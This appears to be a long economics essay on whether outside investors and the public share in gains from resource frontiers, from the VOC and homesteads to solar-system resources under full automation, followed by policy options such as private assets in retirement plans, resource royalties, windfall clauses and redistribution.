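### When outsiders could buy in

Founders usually sell shares because they need money, so one would expect outsiders to own more of a frontier that is expensive to claim.

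| Resource | Cost of a claim | Could outsiders buy in first? | Who kept most of the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spice trade | 6.4 million guilders | Yes | Early shareholders |
| Railway land | Millions of dollars per line | Yes | Insiders, landowners and some investors |
| Surface gold | A journey and simple tools | Rarely | A few miners, traders |
| Homesteads | A small fee and five years of farming | No | Settlers who stayed |
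| Phone licences (lottery) | About $1,250–2,500 per application | Partly, through telephone companies | Lottery winners and telephone companies |
| Bitcoin, 2009–2012 | A home computer and electricity | Individuals could, most funds could not | Miners and buyers who kept their coins |

The cases broadly fit this pattern. Mining gives the best evidence, because the public could buy shares once miners had to dig deep, while many of the same people were looking for metal in the same part of the country before and after. Bitcoin mining changed in a similar way. Still, six famous cases are too few for a real test, and the law explains some of the differences. Homesteads had no shareholders partly because Congress did not let companies claim them. The VOC needed a great deal of capital, but its charter also required it to admit public investors. Its English rival, founded in 1600 for the same trade,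 started with money from about 200 subscribers, mostly merchants.

The phone licences fit the pattern badly. A network was very expensive to build, but the lottery winners were individuals who had put up almost nothing. Outside investors paid for the network, but first they had to pay the winner for permission to build it. Who profits therefore depends on how much money somebody needs before making the claim. If a government grants rights to a resource that is expensive to develop in response to a cheap application, as with today's filings for satellite frequencies, outside investors can miss the gain even though the project could not go ahead without them.

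SpaceX also fits the historical pattern poorly, because it stayed private for so long despite the cost of its rockets. The VOC raised its capital from more than a thousand investors, whereas SpaceX could raise enough from a much smaller group. The pattern probably depends on how much a venture needs compared with what a few rich people and institutions can provide. If their wealth grows faster than the cost of reaching new resources, expensive frontiers could become as closed to other investors as cheap ones.

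### How large the gains were

None of these frontiers would have made much difference to the insider rent rate, ρ, which for modern private companies is around 1% of wealth a year. Gattuso reports an estimate that mobile-phone frequencies were worth $563 million per megahertz nationwide. The two original licences in each market together covered 40 megahertz, so all the licences were worth about $22.5 billion. American households had roughly $19 trillion of wealth in 1988. Even if insiders had received every licence for nothing, they would have gained about 0.12% of household wealth, spread over several years.

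The same rough calculation for homesteads gives a similar result. By 1900, settlers had obtained about 80 million acres. At $10–15 an acre, this land was worth around $1 billion, or a little over 1% of the country's wealth at the time. Spread over 38 years, that is about 0.03% a year, and some of the value came from the settlers' own work. Homesteads were only a small part of the land taken from Native nations, so the full transfer was much larger.

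In 1852 alone, California produced about $81 million of gold, equal to roughly 1% of all American wealth. Bitcoin, after 15 years, was worth about $900 billion when the American funds opened in 2024, or 0.2% of the world's household wealth. But if gold miners on average gained almost nothing after their costs, very little of the gold's value counts towards ρ.

### Missing failures

People remember the frontiers and claimants that succeeded. The VOC operated for almost two centuries and left enormous archives. The Dutch West India Company, which sold shares to the public in the 1620s, had to be wound up in 1674. In the 1690s, Scottish investors promised £400,000 to a company that tried to found a trading colony in Panama. Most of the settlers died, and the survivors abandoned the colony in 1700. An investor who bought shares in every such company would have earned much less than the VOC's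 early shareholders.

Even the evidence on successful companies can mislead. Westfries Archief describes a 150-guilder investment in the VOC that was not very profitable for a long time, although the company is famous for its dividends. A list of the railway companies that existed in 1900 leaves out shareholders who had lost everything when earlier companies went bankrupt.

Claimants' gains also look too large because winners get more attention than losers. Reporters interviewed the plumber who won a phone licence, not the hundreds of thousands of applicants who lost. Early bitcoin miners became rich, but many of the currencies that imitated bitcoin left their miners with coins nobody wants. Clay and Jones partly avoid this problem by using census data, which include unsuccessful miners. The census still misses anyone who died or went home before the census takers arrived, so the average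 outcome for everyone who set out for California may have been even worse.

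## How much of future wealth could come from space

Homesteads and mobile-phone licences made some people rich, but each moved only a small fraction of national wealth in a year. The solar system has vastly more energy than any earlier frontier. But a diversified holder's loss depends on the market price of the solar system's resources, which could stay low for a long time.

### The Sun's output

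The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. People use about 2 × 10^13 watts, counting all fuels and electricity, so the Sun's output is roughly 20 trillion times human energy use. The Earth catches less than half a billionth of this light, but even that is almost 9,000 times what people use.

If energy use doubled every year, it would take 13 years to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth and 44 years to match the Sun's whole output. At 2% growth a year, those 44 doublings would take about 1,500 years.

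Collecting most of this energy would require surrounding the Sun with a vast number of orbiting solar panels, known as a Dyson swarm. The forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* suggests that machines could build one from asteroids in 20 to 60 years if the first panels powered the factories that made the next ones, though its author calls this range a subjective opinion. Most of the growth would come at the end. In an earlier plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, which the essay draws on, the machines mine 99% of the material in the last four of 31 years.

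### Why more energy does not mean as much more money

Trammell and Patel give the example of a few people who own every oasis in a desert. Each owner can earn more by digging another oasis. If they all keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, they have many times as much water to sell, but its price falls by an even larger factor, so their combined income goes down.

Natural resources earn a small share of world income today, although nobody could live without them. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) puts the share at less than 5%, counting fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture. The share has shown no trend over the past half century, even though the world's population doubled, leaving less land and fewer minerals per person.

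A simple model shows what a 5% share implies. Suppose that

output = K^0.35 × L^0.60 × E^0.05

where K is machines and buildings, L is labour and E is natural resources. Each exponent is also the fraction of income that goes to the owners of that input. If E grows 20 trillion times larger and nothing else changes, output rises only 4.6-fold. The owners of natural resources still receive 5% of it, and the price of a unit of energy falls to about a four-trillionth of its old level. If people also build enough machines to keep K in proportion to output, output rises about tenfold.

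Full automation changes this result. If machines do all the work, L drops out and the exponent on K becomes 0.95. More output then pays for more machines, which produce more output, until output has grown by the same factor as E. The economy can eventually become 20 trillion times larger, even though natural resources still earn only 5% of income.

The other 95% goes to the owners of the machines, which somebody had to pay for. A diversified holder whose companies build a proportionate part of the machines could therefore keep most of its initial share of world wealth without owning any sunlight. Claims to sunlight would make up more than 5% of wealth, because machines wear out and sunlight needs no replacement. The holder would also depend on the claimants to rent out their sites, and a claimant who kept other companies' machines away could take much of the 95% as well.

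### When sunlight becomes scarce

Trammell and Patel expect the 5% share to approach 100% if civilization nears the limits of technology and fills the available space with solar panels and robot factories.

Suppose a region of space has enough sunlight for a million robots, and each robot can build a copy of itself in a month. While there are only a thousand robots, sunlight is free and the robots' owners receive all the income. Ten months later, a million robots are using all the sunlight, and another robot is useless without a share of it. Competition pushes the price of using a robot down to the cost of copying it, and the rest of the income goes to whoever owns the sunlight.

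A company that doubled its factories today would struggle to staff them, so it has little reason to fill a desert with them. Robots that build and run factories would remove this labour shortage, and land, materials and energy would become the next limits on expansion.

Waste heat would also become a problem on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the planet would warm by about 25°C if fusion plants on the ground produced half as much power as the sunlight that falls on the Earth. The warming would be serious much earlier, since fusion plants that produced 100 times today's energy use would add about as much heat as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Energy use would reach that level in fewer than seven doublings, so a fast-growing industry would soon have a reason to move into space.

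Expanding into space would at first make sunlight and sites cheaper by increasing their supply. Owners of space resources might earn little until the solar system began to fill up, and by then the best sites would already have owners.

A claim can therefore be cheap today even if its owners will one day receive most of the world's income. Suppose a site will yield nothing for 40 years and then $1 billion a year forever. If investors can earn 5% elsewhere, they will pay about $2.8 billion for it now. If automation lets them earn 30%, they will pay only about $92,000. Savers could afford many such claims if they were for sale.

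### A short delay can decide who owns the solar system

Paul Christiano disregarded the timing of space colonization in 2019 because astronomical change takes far longer than any delay people are likely to cause. The Sun will shine for about another five billion years, so waiting a century to use it would waste a fifty-millionth of its remaining light. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach, but only about one in several billion each year. The LessWrong discussion *To reduce astronomical waste* concludes that a civilization should take its time and do its research before expanding into space, unless it has competitors.

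When there are competitors, even a short delay can decide who owns most of the resources in space. Suppose one company launches a solar collector that copies itself every year, as does each copy, and a second company launches an identical one a year later. When the collectors run out of room, the first company owns two-thirds of them. With a five-year lead, it owns 97%. If the collectors copy themselves every month, a one-year lead gives it more than 99.9%. Humanity as a whole gets almost the same amount of energy in each case.

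The essay on the three stages of competition estimates that if a company spent $500 million on the first collectors, a rival who noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up. The essay also suggests that the first company could pass off its work as asteroid mining for a while.

Commenters gave good reasons to doubt that a lead would be so decisive. One pointed out that nobody with self-copying machines would wait a year to use them, any more than a country would decide not to grow for a century. Another compared today's space technology to a medieval blacksmith's shop and a self-copying space factory to a modern battery plant, and thought closing the gap would take an effort too large to hide. Even a completed swarm might not be safe, because, as the essay itself notes, a rival could build panels closer to the Sun and shade the first owner's.

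In an essay for Forethought (2025), Tom Davidson explains how a country could get far enough ahead to take most of the solar system. If AI systems can do all human work, a country can turn output into more workers, so larger economies grow faster. A country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could then outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks it would succeed only if it stopped others from copying its technology, which would take a large and well-coordinated effort.

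Space could also make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of world output for a few years because it has the best technology. If everyone stays on Earth, other countries eventually learn the same techniques and catch up. But if countries claim space resources in proportion to their output during those years, the leader keeps 90% of the solar system's resources even after the others catch up technologically.

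Davidson considers it unlikely, though plausible, that a single company could do the same. The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion of self-copying machines and had nine months before its rivals caught up would need its machines to double every month to overtake everyone else ($1 trillion × 2^9 = $512 trillion). Davidson estimates that the doubling time soon after full automation would be about a year. The company would also have to persuade its government not to intervene.

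### Patient investors

Trammell and Patel expect the largest share of future wealth to go to people who start rich, save nearly everything and take the right amount of risk. They use the Kelly rule, under which the right amount is whatever maximizes the average growth rate of wealth rather than its average size.

An investment with an even chance each year of doubling or losing 60% gains 20% a year on average. But an investor who puts all their wealth into it typically loses about 11% a year, because one good year and one bad year together turn $100 into $80. Someone who follows the Kelly rule puts in a third of their wealth each year, keeps the rest in cash, and typically gains about 3% a year. If everybody saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, people who roughly follow the Kelly rule almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth.

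If a founder claims an asteroid and sells no shares, a diversified investor can't buy "the same investments", however patient they are. Trammell and Patel accept that if rich people have access to better investments, the eventual owners will come from those who started out richest.

Patience can also add to the advantage of claiming early, because a patient claimant can hold a site for decades while it earns nothing, whereas one who needs income will sell it.

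### Races to other stars

A head start matters less for distant destinations than for near ones. Suppose one probe travels at 50% of the speed of light and another at 51%. The nearest star is just over four light years away, and the slower probe would get there first if it had a head start of more than two months. To reach a galaxy a million light years away first, it would need a head start of about 39,000 years. A group that spends a century building faster probes could therefore still be first to reach almost everything beyond the nearest stars.

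Faster probes need more energy, so whoever controls the Sun's output has a great advantage in the race for other stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that humanity could reach about 10 billion galaxies, and that launching a one-kilogram probe towards each at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. The same launches would take millions of years of human energy use at today's rate. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* finds that when two groups race to settle the universe, the one with more resources can completely shut out the other.

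Such a race might penalize people who want to think before they act, because they might launch their probes later than reckless groups. A commenter on *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, raised this as a possible failure of the strategy-stealing assumption.

Some kinds of reflection would barely slow a group down. It could launch probes that take possession of a galaxy and then wait for instructions. If a probe travels at 99% of the speed of light to a galaxy a million light years away, the group would have about 10,000 years after the launch to decide what to do with the galaxy, because a radio message sent then would arrive at the same time as the probe. But the group would have to decide before the launch whether to go ahead and whether its probes were safe, and taking longer over those decisions would put it at a disadvantage in a race.

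### Burning resources for speed

Settlers who hurry may also use up much of what they are trying to claim. Suppose two groups could divide 100 galaxies. If both travel slowly, each gets 50. If one burns the equivalent of 30% of its galaxies as fuel for extra speed, it might reach 80 first and keep the equivalent of 56, leaving 20 for the other. If both do this, each reaches 50 and keeps the equivalent of 35. Each group does better by burning the fuel whatever the other does, but both would keep more if neither did.

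The economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued that such competition would determine how settlers behave at the edge of expansion, because the settlers there are by definition the ones who spread fastest. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) assumes that after a million years of research, technology will hardly improve and almost everyone will have the same technology. This would be bad for claimants, because in the earlier models the race uses up most or all of the gain when rivals are equal.

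They also undermine Jessica Taylor's argument that a majority can keep its share by copying its opponents. Her argument assumes that the players divide a fixed total, but in the example, racing reduces the total from 100 galaxies to 70. Wei Dai makes this objection in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, where he compares space colonization to a tragedy of the commons, like overfishing.

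If both groups want to use the galaxies for something, they have a strong reason to agree on a slower pace. Carlsmith considers this an easier problem than "locusts" would be. Locusts would care only about spreading, so they would have no reason to save fuel. A group that wants to keep its galaxies cannot copy the locusts without giving up what it wanted, and it has nothing to offer them in return for slowing down.

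The commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought this danger was smaller than Carlsmith did. The commenter considered it about 80% likely that settled systems are easier to defend than to attack, in which case locusts can take only what they reach first. On that view, even unrestricted competition with them would reduce the future's value by about 20% on average.

### Three outcomes for a diversified holder

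Suppose all existing wealth consists of listed shares, and somebody claims space resources worth ten times as much after costs. The table applies the earlier formula for a single large claim to three people who own index funds. A value of 1 means the person has an equal share of the world's wealth.

| Who gets the resources | Holder with a tenth of average wealth | Holder with average wealth | Holder with ten times average wealth |
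|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies, in proportion to their value | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |
| One listed company, with 5% of its shares in public hands | 0.014 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| One private company or foreign government | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| Everyone alive, in equal parts, by agreement | 0.92 | 1 | 1.8 |

Whether the single claimant is private or newly listed makes little difference to the holder, because the founder and early investors still own most of a company like SpaceX soon after it lists. The holder would keep far more if the claim came decades later, after these owners had sold most of their shares to the public.

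If a government makes the claim, what a shareholder gains depends on where they live and how the government uses the money. The country's citizens might get lower taxes or better services, regardless of which shares they own. Foreign shareholders would get nothing unless the government hired their companies or sold them part of the claim.

Dividing the resources equally by agreement is best for holders with less than average wealth. A rich holder would lose most of their initial share of total wealth under an equal division, but would do worse if one private company took everything. Governments could also divide the resources in proportion to each country's current output or space spending, which would favour people in rich countries.

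MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why rivals might agree to share before they know who will win. The United States and China would probably each prefer a guaranteed 20% of an enormously richer world to a 20% chance of owning all of it, because the first few planets would already give their people everything they could want. Once one country was clearly ahead, it would have much less reason to share.

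MacAskill and Moorhouse expect governments to decide soon who may own minerals from asteroids, and think these decisions could set precedents for much larger resources. Early rules may also persist, since the last major treaty on space has lasted nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing now on rules that take effect later, for example once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's, because countries may accept limits more easily while the resources are worth little.

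80,000 Hours' *Space governance* also favours allocating property in advance. It doubts that governments could agree on a long delay, given the commercial and military reasons to go ahead. Any country or company that expected to win the race would also oppose an agreement on ownership, for some of the same reasons.

### Would anyone honour the shares?

Scott Alexander makes fun of worries about future inequality in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026). He thinks AI will most likely bring either extinction or plenty for everyone, with only a small chance that a few people will own almost everything. He argues that even then, the worst case for everyone else would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies, because Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth.

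With 10 billion galaxies within reach, each of the 8 billion people alive today could have a whole galaxy of about 100 billion stars. Someone who had only a moon could live in luxury but would have almost no say in the future. They would also owe the moon to a founder's generosity, and owning an index fund would not entitle them to it.

*On owning galaxies* objects that the whole discussion lacks imagination. Its author doubts that property rights will survive the arrival of superhuman AI, let alone that anyone will exchange shares in OpenAI for moons and galaxies. If the author is right, today's shares would be worthless, whichever company claimed the resources in space.

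Even if property rights survive, shares would be much easier to enforce near the Earth. A radio message takes about four hours to reach Neptune, so a company anywhere among the planets could send accounts to its shareholders and obey a court on Earth. The company would probably also need customers, spare parts or permits from Earth, and a court could cut these off if the company refused to pay.

A company that settled another star would be much harder to control. If the star were ten light years away, a court order would take ten years to arrive, and if star systems are easy to defend, nobody could enforce it. Defences that protect the settlers from rivals would also protect them from their own shareholders. The directors of the Dutch East India Company could defy even shareholders who lived in the same city.

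Dividends would also take a long time to arrive. If a probe travelled to this star at almost the speed of light and immediately sent back something valuable, such as a scientific discovery, shareholders would wait about 20 years. At an interest rate of 5%, each dollar is worth 38 cents today, and at 30% it is worth half a cent. Income from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, is worth nothing at any ordinary interest rate, so a claim there matters only to people who care what happens in Andromeda.

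Shareholders would have to protect their interests before the probes left. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that advanced AI could let people make commitments that last indefinitely, even if they later change their minds. A company could build its probes to divide among its shareholders whatever the probes settled, or to use it as the shareholders had instructed. Investors could insist on this while the company still needed their money or votes, but a founder with 85% of the votes could refuse.

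## Ways to give outside investors and the public a share

A founder with 85% of the votes can refuse to promise outsiders anything once the company no longer needs their money. Outsiders have more bargaining power earlier, while the company still needs capital, a licence or a launch site. They should ask for different things depending on whether they fall behind because private companies sell them no shares or because claimants pay nothing for the resources they take.

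### Private shares in retirement accounts

Americans hold about $10 trillion in 401(k) accounts, workplace retirement plans in which each worker chooses from a menu of funds picked by the employer. Employers may put private investments on the menu, but few do, partly because workers could sue them over high fees. In 2024, 4% of these plans offered alternative investments, which made up 0.1% of total holdings, according to National Law Review's *DOL Proposes New Safe Harbor for Selection of Designated Investment Alternatives* (2026).

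To reassure employers, the Department of Labor proposed a rule in March 2026 under which courts would presume that an employer had acted prudently if it had considered an investment's performance, fees, liquidity, valuation, benchmarks and complexity. Antonelli (2026), in *Should you fear private market assets in your 401(k)?*, supports the change. *The Labor Department's Final Rule on Private Assets in 401(k) Plans* (2026) reports that the final version reached the White House for review on 5 November. Employers would still not have to offer private assets. An analyst quoted in *Employers that want to offer 401(k) participants access to private equity* (Sahadi, 2026) expected the rule to take several years to have a real effect, because employers would wait for courts to confirm that it protects them.

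The Securities and Exchange Commission is considering changes to how people can invest savings held outside retirement accounts. In September, SEC (2026) asked for comments on letting people qualify as accredited investors by passing an exam or holding a credential such as an accountant's licence, as well as through wealth or income. The commission also proposed letting managers of retail funds charge a share of the fund's gains, as managers of private funds do, in the hope that they would offer similar investments to the public.

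Ordinary funds, which let investors withdraw money any day, can hold at most 15% of their assets in investments that are hard to sell, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda*. Interval funds can hold more because they buy back shares only at set times. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Proposes Amendments To Expand Retail Access To Private Markets* (2026) reports that the number of interval funds grew from 58 in 2020, with $38 billion in assets, to 139 in 2025, with $101 billion.

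### What savers would pay and what they would get

Money Talks News' *Trump's Labor Department Is Opening Your 401(k) to Private Equity* (2026) reports that when the retirement company Empower announced private investments for workplace plans in 2025, fees ranged from 1% to 1.6% a year and private assets could generally make up at most 10% of a saver's portfolio. A 1.3% fee on that 10% would cost 0.13% of the whole portfolio each year, or about 6% over fifty years. If the private assets beat listed shares by three percentage points a year before fees, the whole portfolio would return an extra 0.17% a year after fees. That would offset only a sixth of an insider rent rate, ρ, of 1%.

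Even the three points are optimistic. The Government Accountability Office (*401(k) Plan Investments*, November 2026) reviewed research on private equity funds, which buy stakes in private companies, and found no consensus on whether they beat listed shares. The campaign group PESP (2026) calculated that the 15 largest private equity funds that accept new money continuously had a median return of 11.97% in 2025, about half the 22.34% return of listed shares. One year of returns is weak evidence, especially when those returns depend on estimated prices.

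The SEC's proposal could make those estimates less reliable. A manager could take up to 20% of a gain before the investment is sold, and in many funds the manager also values the investments, as National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Expand Retailization of Private Markets* points out. If the manager raised a startup's estimated value from $100 million to $200 million, the fee could be $20 million. If the startup later sold for $100 million, savers would have paid for a gain they never received, unless the contract required a refund. The proposal would leave such protections to the fund's board.

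Savers may also get the investments that better-informed buyers reject, since a manager who knows which companies are worth less than outsiders think can sell those to a retail fund and keep the rest. Managers have more reason to do this when other buyers are scarce. According to NYU Stern's *The Labor Department’s Proposed 401(k) Rule Protects Private Equity, Not Retirees*, fundraising for new buyout deals fell by 35% from 2023 to 2025.

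In *Private Equity for All*, the law professors Clayton and de Fontenay (2026) argue that large-scale access to private markets would destroy the gains savers hoped for. More money would compete for the same deals, so funds would pay higher prices and earn lower returns. Founders who sell would receive those higher prices, and wider access could even raise ρ. Clayton and de Fontenay also stress that nobody can index private markets, so two savers of the same age with the same salary could retire with very different sums.

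Savers might also be unable to withdraw their money when they want it. Private credit funds, which lend to companies, typically limit total withdrawals to about 5% of the fund each quarter. In early 2026, investors in one Blue Owl fund asked to withdraw 41%.

### Bringing companies to the stock market sooner

An earlier listing would let index funds buy without these fees. American law once pushed successful companies to list earlier. Until 2012, a company with more than 500 shareholders of record generally had to publish its accounts even if it was private. Google passed that limit in 2003 and listed the next year at a value of about $23 billion. Its parent company has since grown to more than a hundred times that value, and public shareholders received much of the gain. In 2012, Congress raised the limit to 2,000 and stopped counting most employees who had received shares as pay.

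Restoring the old limit would put pressure on companies with many small investors, but a founder who has sold no shares would never reach it. Congress could instead require every company above a certain value to publish accounts, though that would not oblige anyone to sell shares. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing private companies more heavily than listed ones. That would give even a self-financing founder a reason to list, but the founder might still sell only 4% of the company, as SpaceX did.

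The other approach is to make going public less burdensome. Brotman (2026), in *I’ve spent 25 years in venture capital*, blames the cost of regulation and lawsuits for keeping companies private, and notes that the Wilshire 5000 index, which once included about 5,000 companies, now contains about 3,100. Brotman would make some shareholders who lose a lawsuit pay the company's legal costs. This could help a company worth $100 million, for which a $10 million legal fight is a serious threat, but it would matter much less to OpenAI. It would also weaken one of the few ways that small shareholders can challenge a founder who controls the votes.

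### Public funds that own part of AI companies

Brotman mainly proposes an American sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned fund that would invest in new companies alongside venture capitalists. Brotman runs a venture capital firm, which might benefit from such a fund. More than 90 countries have sovereign wealth funds, and the American government has begun to take stakes in individual companies. In August 2025, it acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly money it had already promised as grants.

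A public fund can buy private shares on behalf of people who have no savings, and it is large enough to inspect what it buys. But if it pays the full price, the founder keeps the rent and ρ does not fall. The public gains only if the company does better than the price implied, as with the early investors in Gârleanu and Panageas's model. The government also has to raise the money, and a fund that borrows at 5% to buy shares exposes taxpayers to any losses.

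Companies could instead give the fund some of their own shares. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed that large companies give 2.5% of their value in shares each year. After thirty years, the original owners would hold about 47% of the company. This suits private companies well because 2.5% of the shares is 2.5% of the value, even if nobody knows what the company is worth.

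This would dilute index funds too. An investor with average wealth and a diversified portfolio who received an equal part of the fund would roughly break even on listed companies' payments and gain from private companies' payments. The main objection is that a government that owns a large part of an AI company profits when it regulates the company lightly.

### Charging for oil, and for the Moon

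Norway takes most of the value of its oil before the rest reaches private shareholders. Oil companies pay a marginal tax rate of 78% on profits, but they can deduct costs, and the government refunds most of the tax value of their losses. The state therefore works roughly like a partner that pays 78% of the costs and takes 78% of the proceeds. A field worth $200 million more than it costs to develop leaves the company with $44 million, so the company still has a reason to drill.

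Norway's government puts its oil income into a fund that was worth about $2.1 trillion at the end of 2025, more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. The government aims to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3% a year. The fund owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares, but it may buy shares in a private company only if the company plans to list. Norway has captured the rent from its own oil, but its exposure to ventures closed to outside investors is the same as any other diversified investor's.

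Alaska's constitution has required the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties in a permanent fund since 1976. The state has paid every eligible resident a yearly dividend from the fund since 1982, most recently $1,000 in 2025. Politicians can change the size of the dividend, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half.

A royalty takes a percentage of what a resource produces, so it raises more than an auction when the resource turns out to be worth far more than bidders expected. If bidders value a site at $10 billion and it turns out to be worth $1 trillion, an auction raises at most about $10 billion, while a royalty of 20% of the value raises $200 billion. However, a high royalty on output can make a marginal site not worth mining. Norway avoids this problem by taxing profits.

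Each government has to authorize what its own companies do on the Moon, though none can auction the Moon itself. As a condition of authorization, a government could require a mining company to give a public fund 20% of its profits from extracted material. The company might then move to a country that charges less, and Luxembourg would have little reason to match the charge because it passed its space mining law to attract such companies.

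### The limit on resource taxes

Trammell and Patel explain why even a perfect resource tax would not preserve people's share of total wealth. If a site earns its owner $1 billion a year, nobody will want to own it if the yearly tax is more than $1 billion. Likewise, natural resources earn about 5% of the world's income, so a tax on them cannot raise more than about 5% of that income.

Five percent of today's world output of roughly $120 trillion would be $6 trillion, or about $730 a year for each person. If automation made output a hundred times larger and the share stayed at 5%, each person would receive $73,000 a year, and the average income would be nearly $1.5 million. People could live well on $73,000, but those with no other income would have a twentieth of the average.

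Such a tax has two advantages over other taxes. It does not reduce the amount of land, and owners cannot move their land abroad to avoid it. But officials have to separate the value of a resource from the value of what people have built on it, such as a farm's irrigation system. They would face the same problem with a crater full of mining equipment.

Trammell and Patel expect resources to earn nearly all income once civilization approaches its physical limits. If they are right, a 50% tax on resource income that raised 2.5% of world income today would eventually raise almost half of it. Countries that agreed on the rate now would give up very little at first.

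### Sharing the seabed and the Moon

Under the Law of the Sea convention, a company from a rich country that wants a deep-sea mining contract generally has to survey an area large enough for two mines and divide it into two parts of equal estimated value. The International Seabed Authority chooses one part and reserves it for developing countries or for a mining business of its own. The company has a reason to divide the area fairly because it does not know which part it will keep.

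Reserving sites for developing countries has not ensured that they get most of the value. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, obtained exploration rights in reserved areas through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. The two countries can expect payments, but the company's shareholders own the business.

The convention also sets a royalty on production from the parts of a country's continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from its coast. The country pays nothing for the first five years of production, 1% of the value in the sixth year, and one percentage point more each year until the rate reaches 7%. The authority is supposed to distribute the money among member countries. At the full rate, a field that produced $10 billion of oil a year would pay $700 million, or less than nine cents for each person in the world.

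The Moon Agreement has no such figure. Its members promised that when mining was about to become feasible, they would set up a system for sharing the benefits, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that had contributed to exploration. In the United States, the L5 Society, a group that wanted people to settle in space, campaigned against the agreement in 1979 and 1980. The group argued that investors would not pay for a mine if an unknown future authority might take the profits. The Soviet government also disliked the idea of common heritage. Poorer countries had little to gain from joining while the countries able to reach the Moon stayed out. Saudi Arabia, one of the few members, left in 2024.

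Space resources were worth very little in 1979, and the agreement failed anyway. This complicates MacAskill and Moorhouse's advice to agree on rules while those resources are still worth little. A fixed royalty that started near zero might have a better chance, since investors could calculate what they would owe.

### Promises made before the profits arrive

A company can promise to share its profits without waiting for a treaty. *The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any profits that are extremely large compared with the world economy. In one illustrative schedule, a company would pay nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

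With world output at $120 trillion, a company that earned $6 trillion a year would owe about $970 billion, or nearly $120 for each person in the world. Promising to pay this costs a company little today, because it will probably never earn so much. The promise can also help it attract employees and reassure governments.

Companies may cancel such promises once they look expensive. In 2019, OpenAI limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025, before any investor had reached the limit, OpenAI removed it and gave the non-profit about 26% of the shares, with a right to more if the share price rose enough. A contract that outsiders could enforce in court would be harder to cancel than a company's own rules.

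A clause based on profits also works better for AI services than for unowned resources, because a company that holds an asteroid for forty years may become enormously rich without reporting a profit. The clause would have to cover the asteroid itself, for example by giving the public a fixed fraction of every claim.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that companies developing the most advanced AI sell shares to people and governments all over the world, while the country where they operate regulates them. He compares this model with a secret national project and an international laboratory. One attraction is that countries that own part of the leading company have less reason to race against it or sabotage it.

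If a government bought 1% of a company for $15 billion and the company became a hundred times as valuable, the stake would be worth $1.5 trillion, or $30,000 per person in a country of 50 million. Anthropic's listing partly fits this model, although public investors bought only 5–7% and have little control. People without savings gain only if somebody buys shares for them, and foreign owners depend on the host government not to seize the company.

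### Transfers after the event

If nobody has arranged a share in advance, governments can tax the winners afterwards. Such transfers lose money to administration, fraud and avoidance, but Chen argues that explosive growth would make them worthwhile.

In the paper's example, total consumption grows tenfold, but households' share falls from 70% to 3.5%, so they consume half as much as before. The government then takes 30% of the AI owners' consumption and loses 27% of that money in transferring it to households. Households end up with 3.5 times their original consumption.

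The transfer multiplies the households' consumption by seven whether or not the economy grows, so growth does not make it more efficient. Without growth, their consumption would rise from 5% of its original level to 35%, leaving them much poorer than at the start. Their share would also remain below its original level, rising only to about 25%. Because waste increases with the tax rate in this model, raising the tax above about 56% would deliver less money, and the households' share could never exceed about 30%.

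In the model, AI owners neither move away nor invest less. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make moving much easier, because robot factories do not need a local workforce. Suppose one of two equally large economies raises its tax and investors send all new money to the other. At a 5% return, the second economy takes around a decade to hold twice as much capital as the first. At a 100% return, it takes a year at most. Machines might also work in international waters or in space, where no country could easily tax them. Countries could try sanctions against a tax haven, but a haven that attracted enough machines might outgrow the countries sanctioning it.

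*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) concludes that the policies most likely to reduce inequality permanently are giving everyone capital or paying everyone an income funded by taxes on capital. In its framework, nearly all income eventually comes from owning computers and robots, so taxing or redistributing anything else achieves little. People who receive capital can sell it and spend the money, so Trammell and Patel suggest that limiting how fast they spend it might be necessary.

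Trammell and Patel also consider a minimum spending rate for the rich, like the 5% a year that American foundations generally have to spend. This would stop an AI agent or a miser from growing richer relative to everyone else by spending nothing. But a founder who claimed an asteroid for free would still keep the rent from it.

### Claimants beyond the reach of a court

A state can ignore most of these remedies because it sells no shares, pays no tax to foreigners and needs nobody's licence. Its own citizens may benefit, as Norwegians do from their oil, but foreigners have to rely on treaties and on whatever the state still needs from them, such as computer chips, fuel or customers. They can use that need to bargain for a share before the claim succeeds. Afterwards, a state that can supply itself has little to lose by breaking the agreement.

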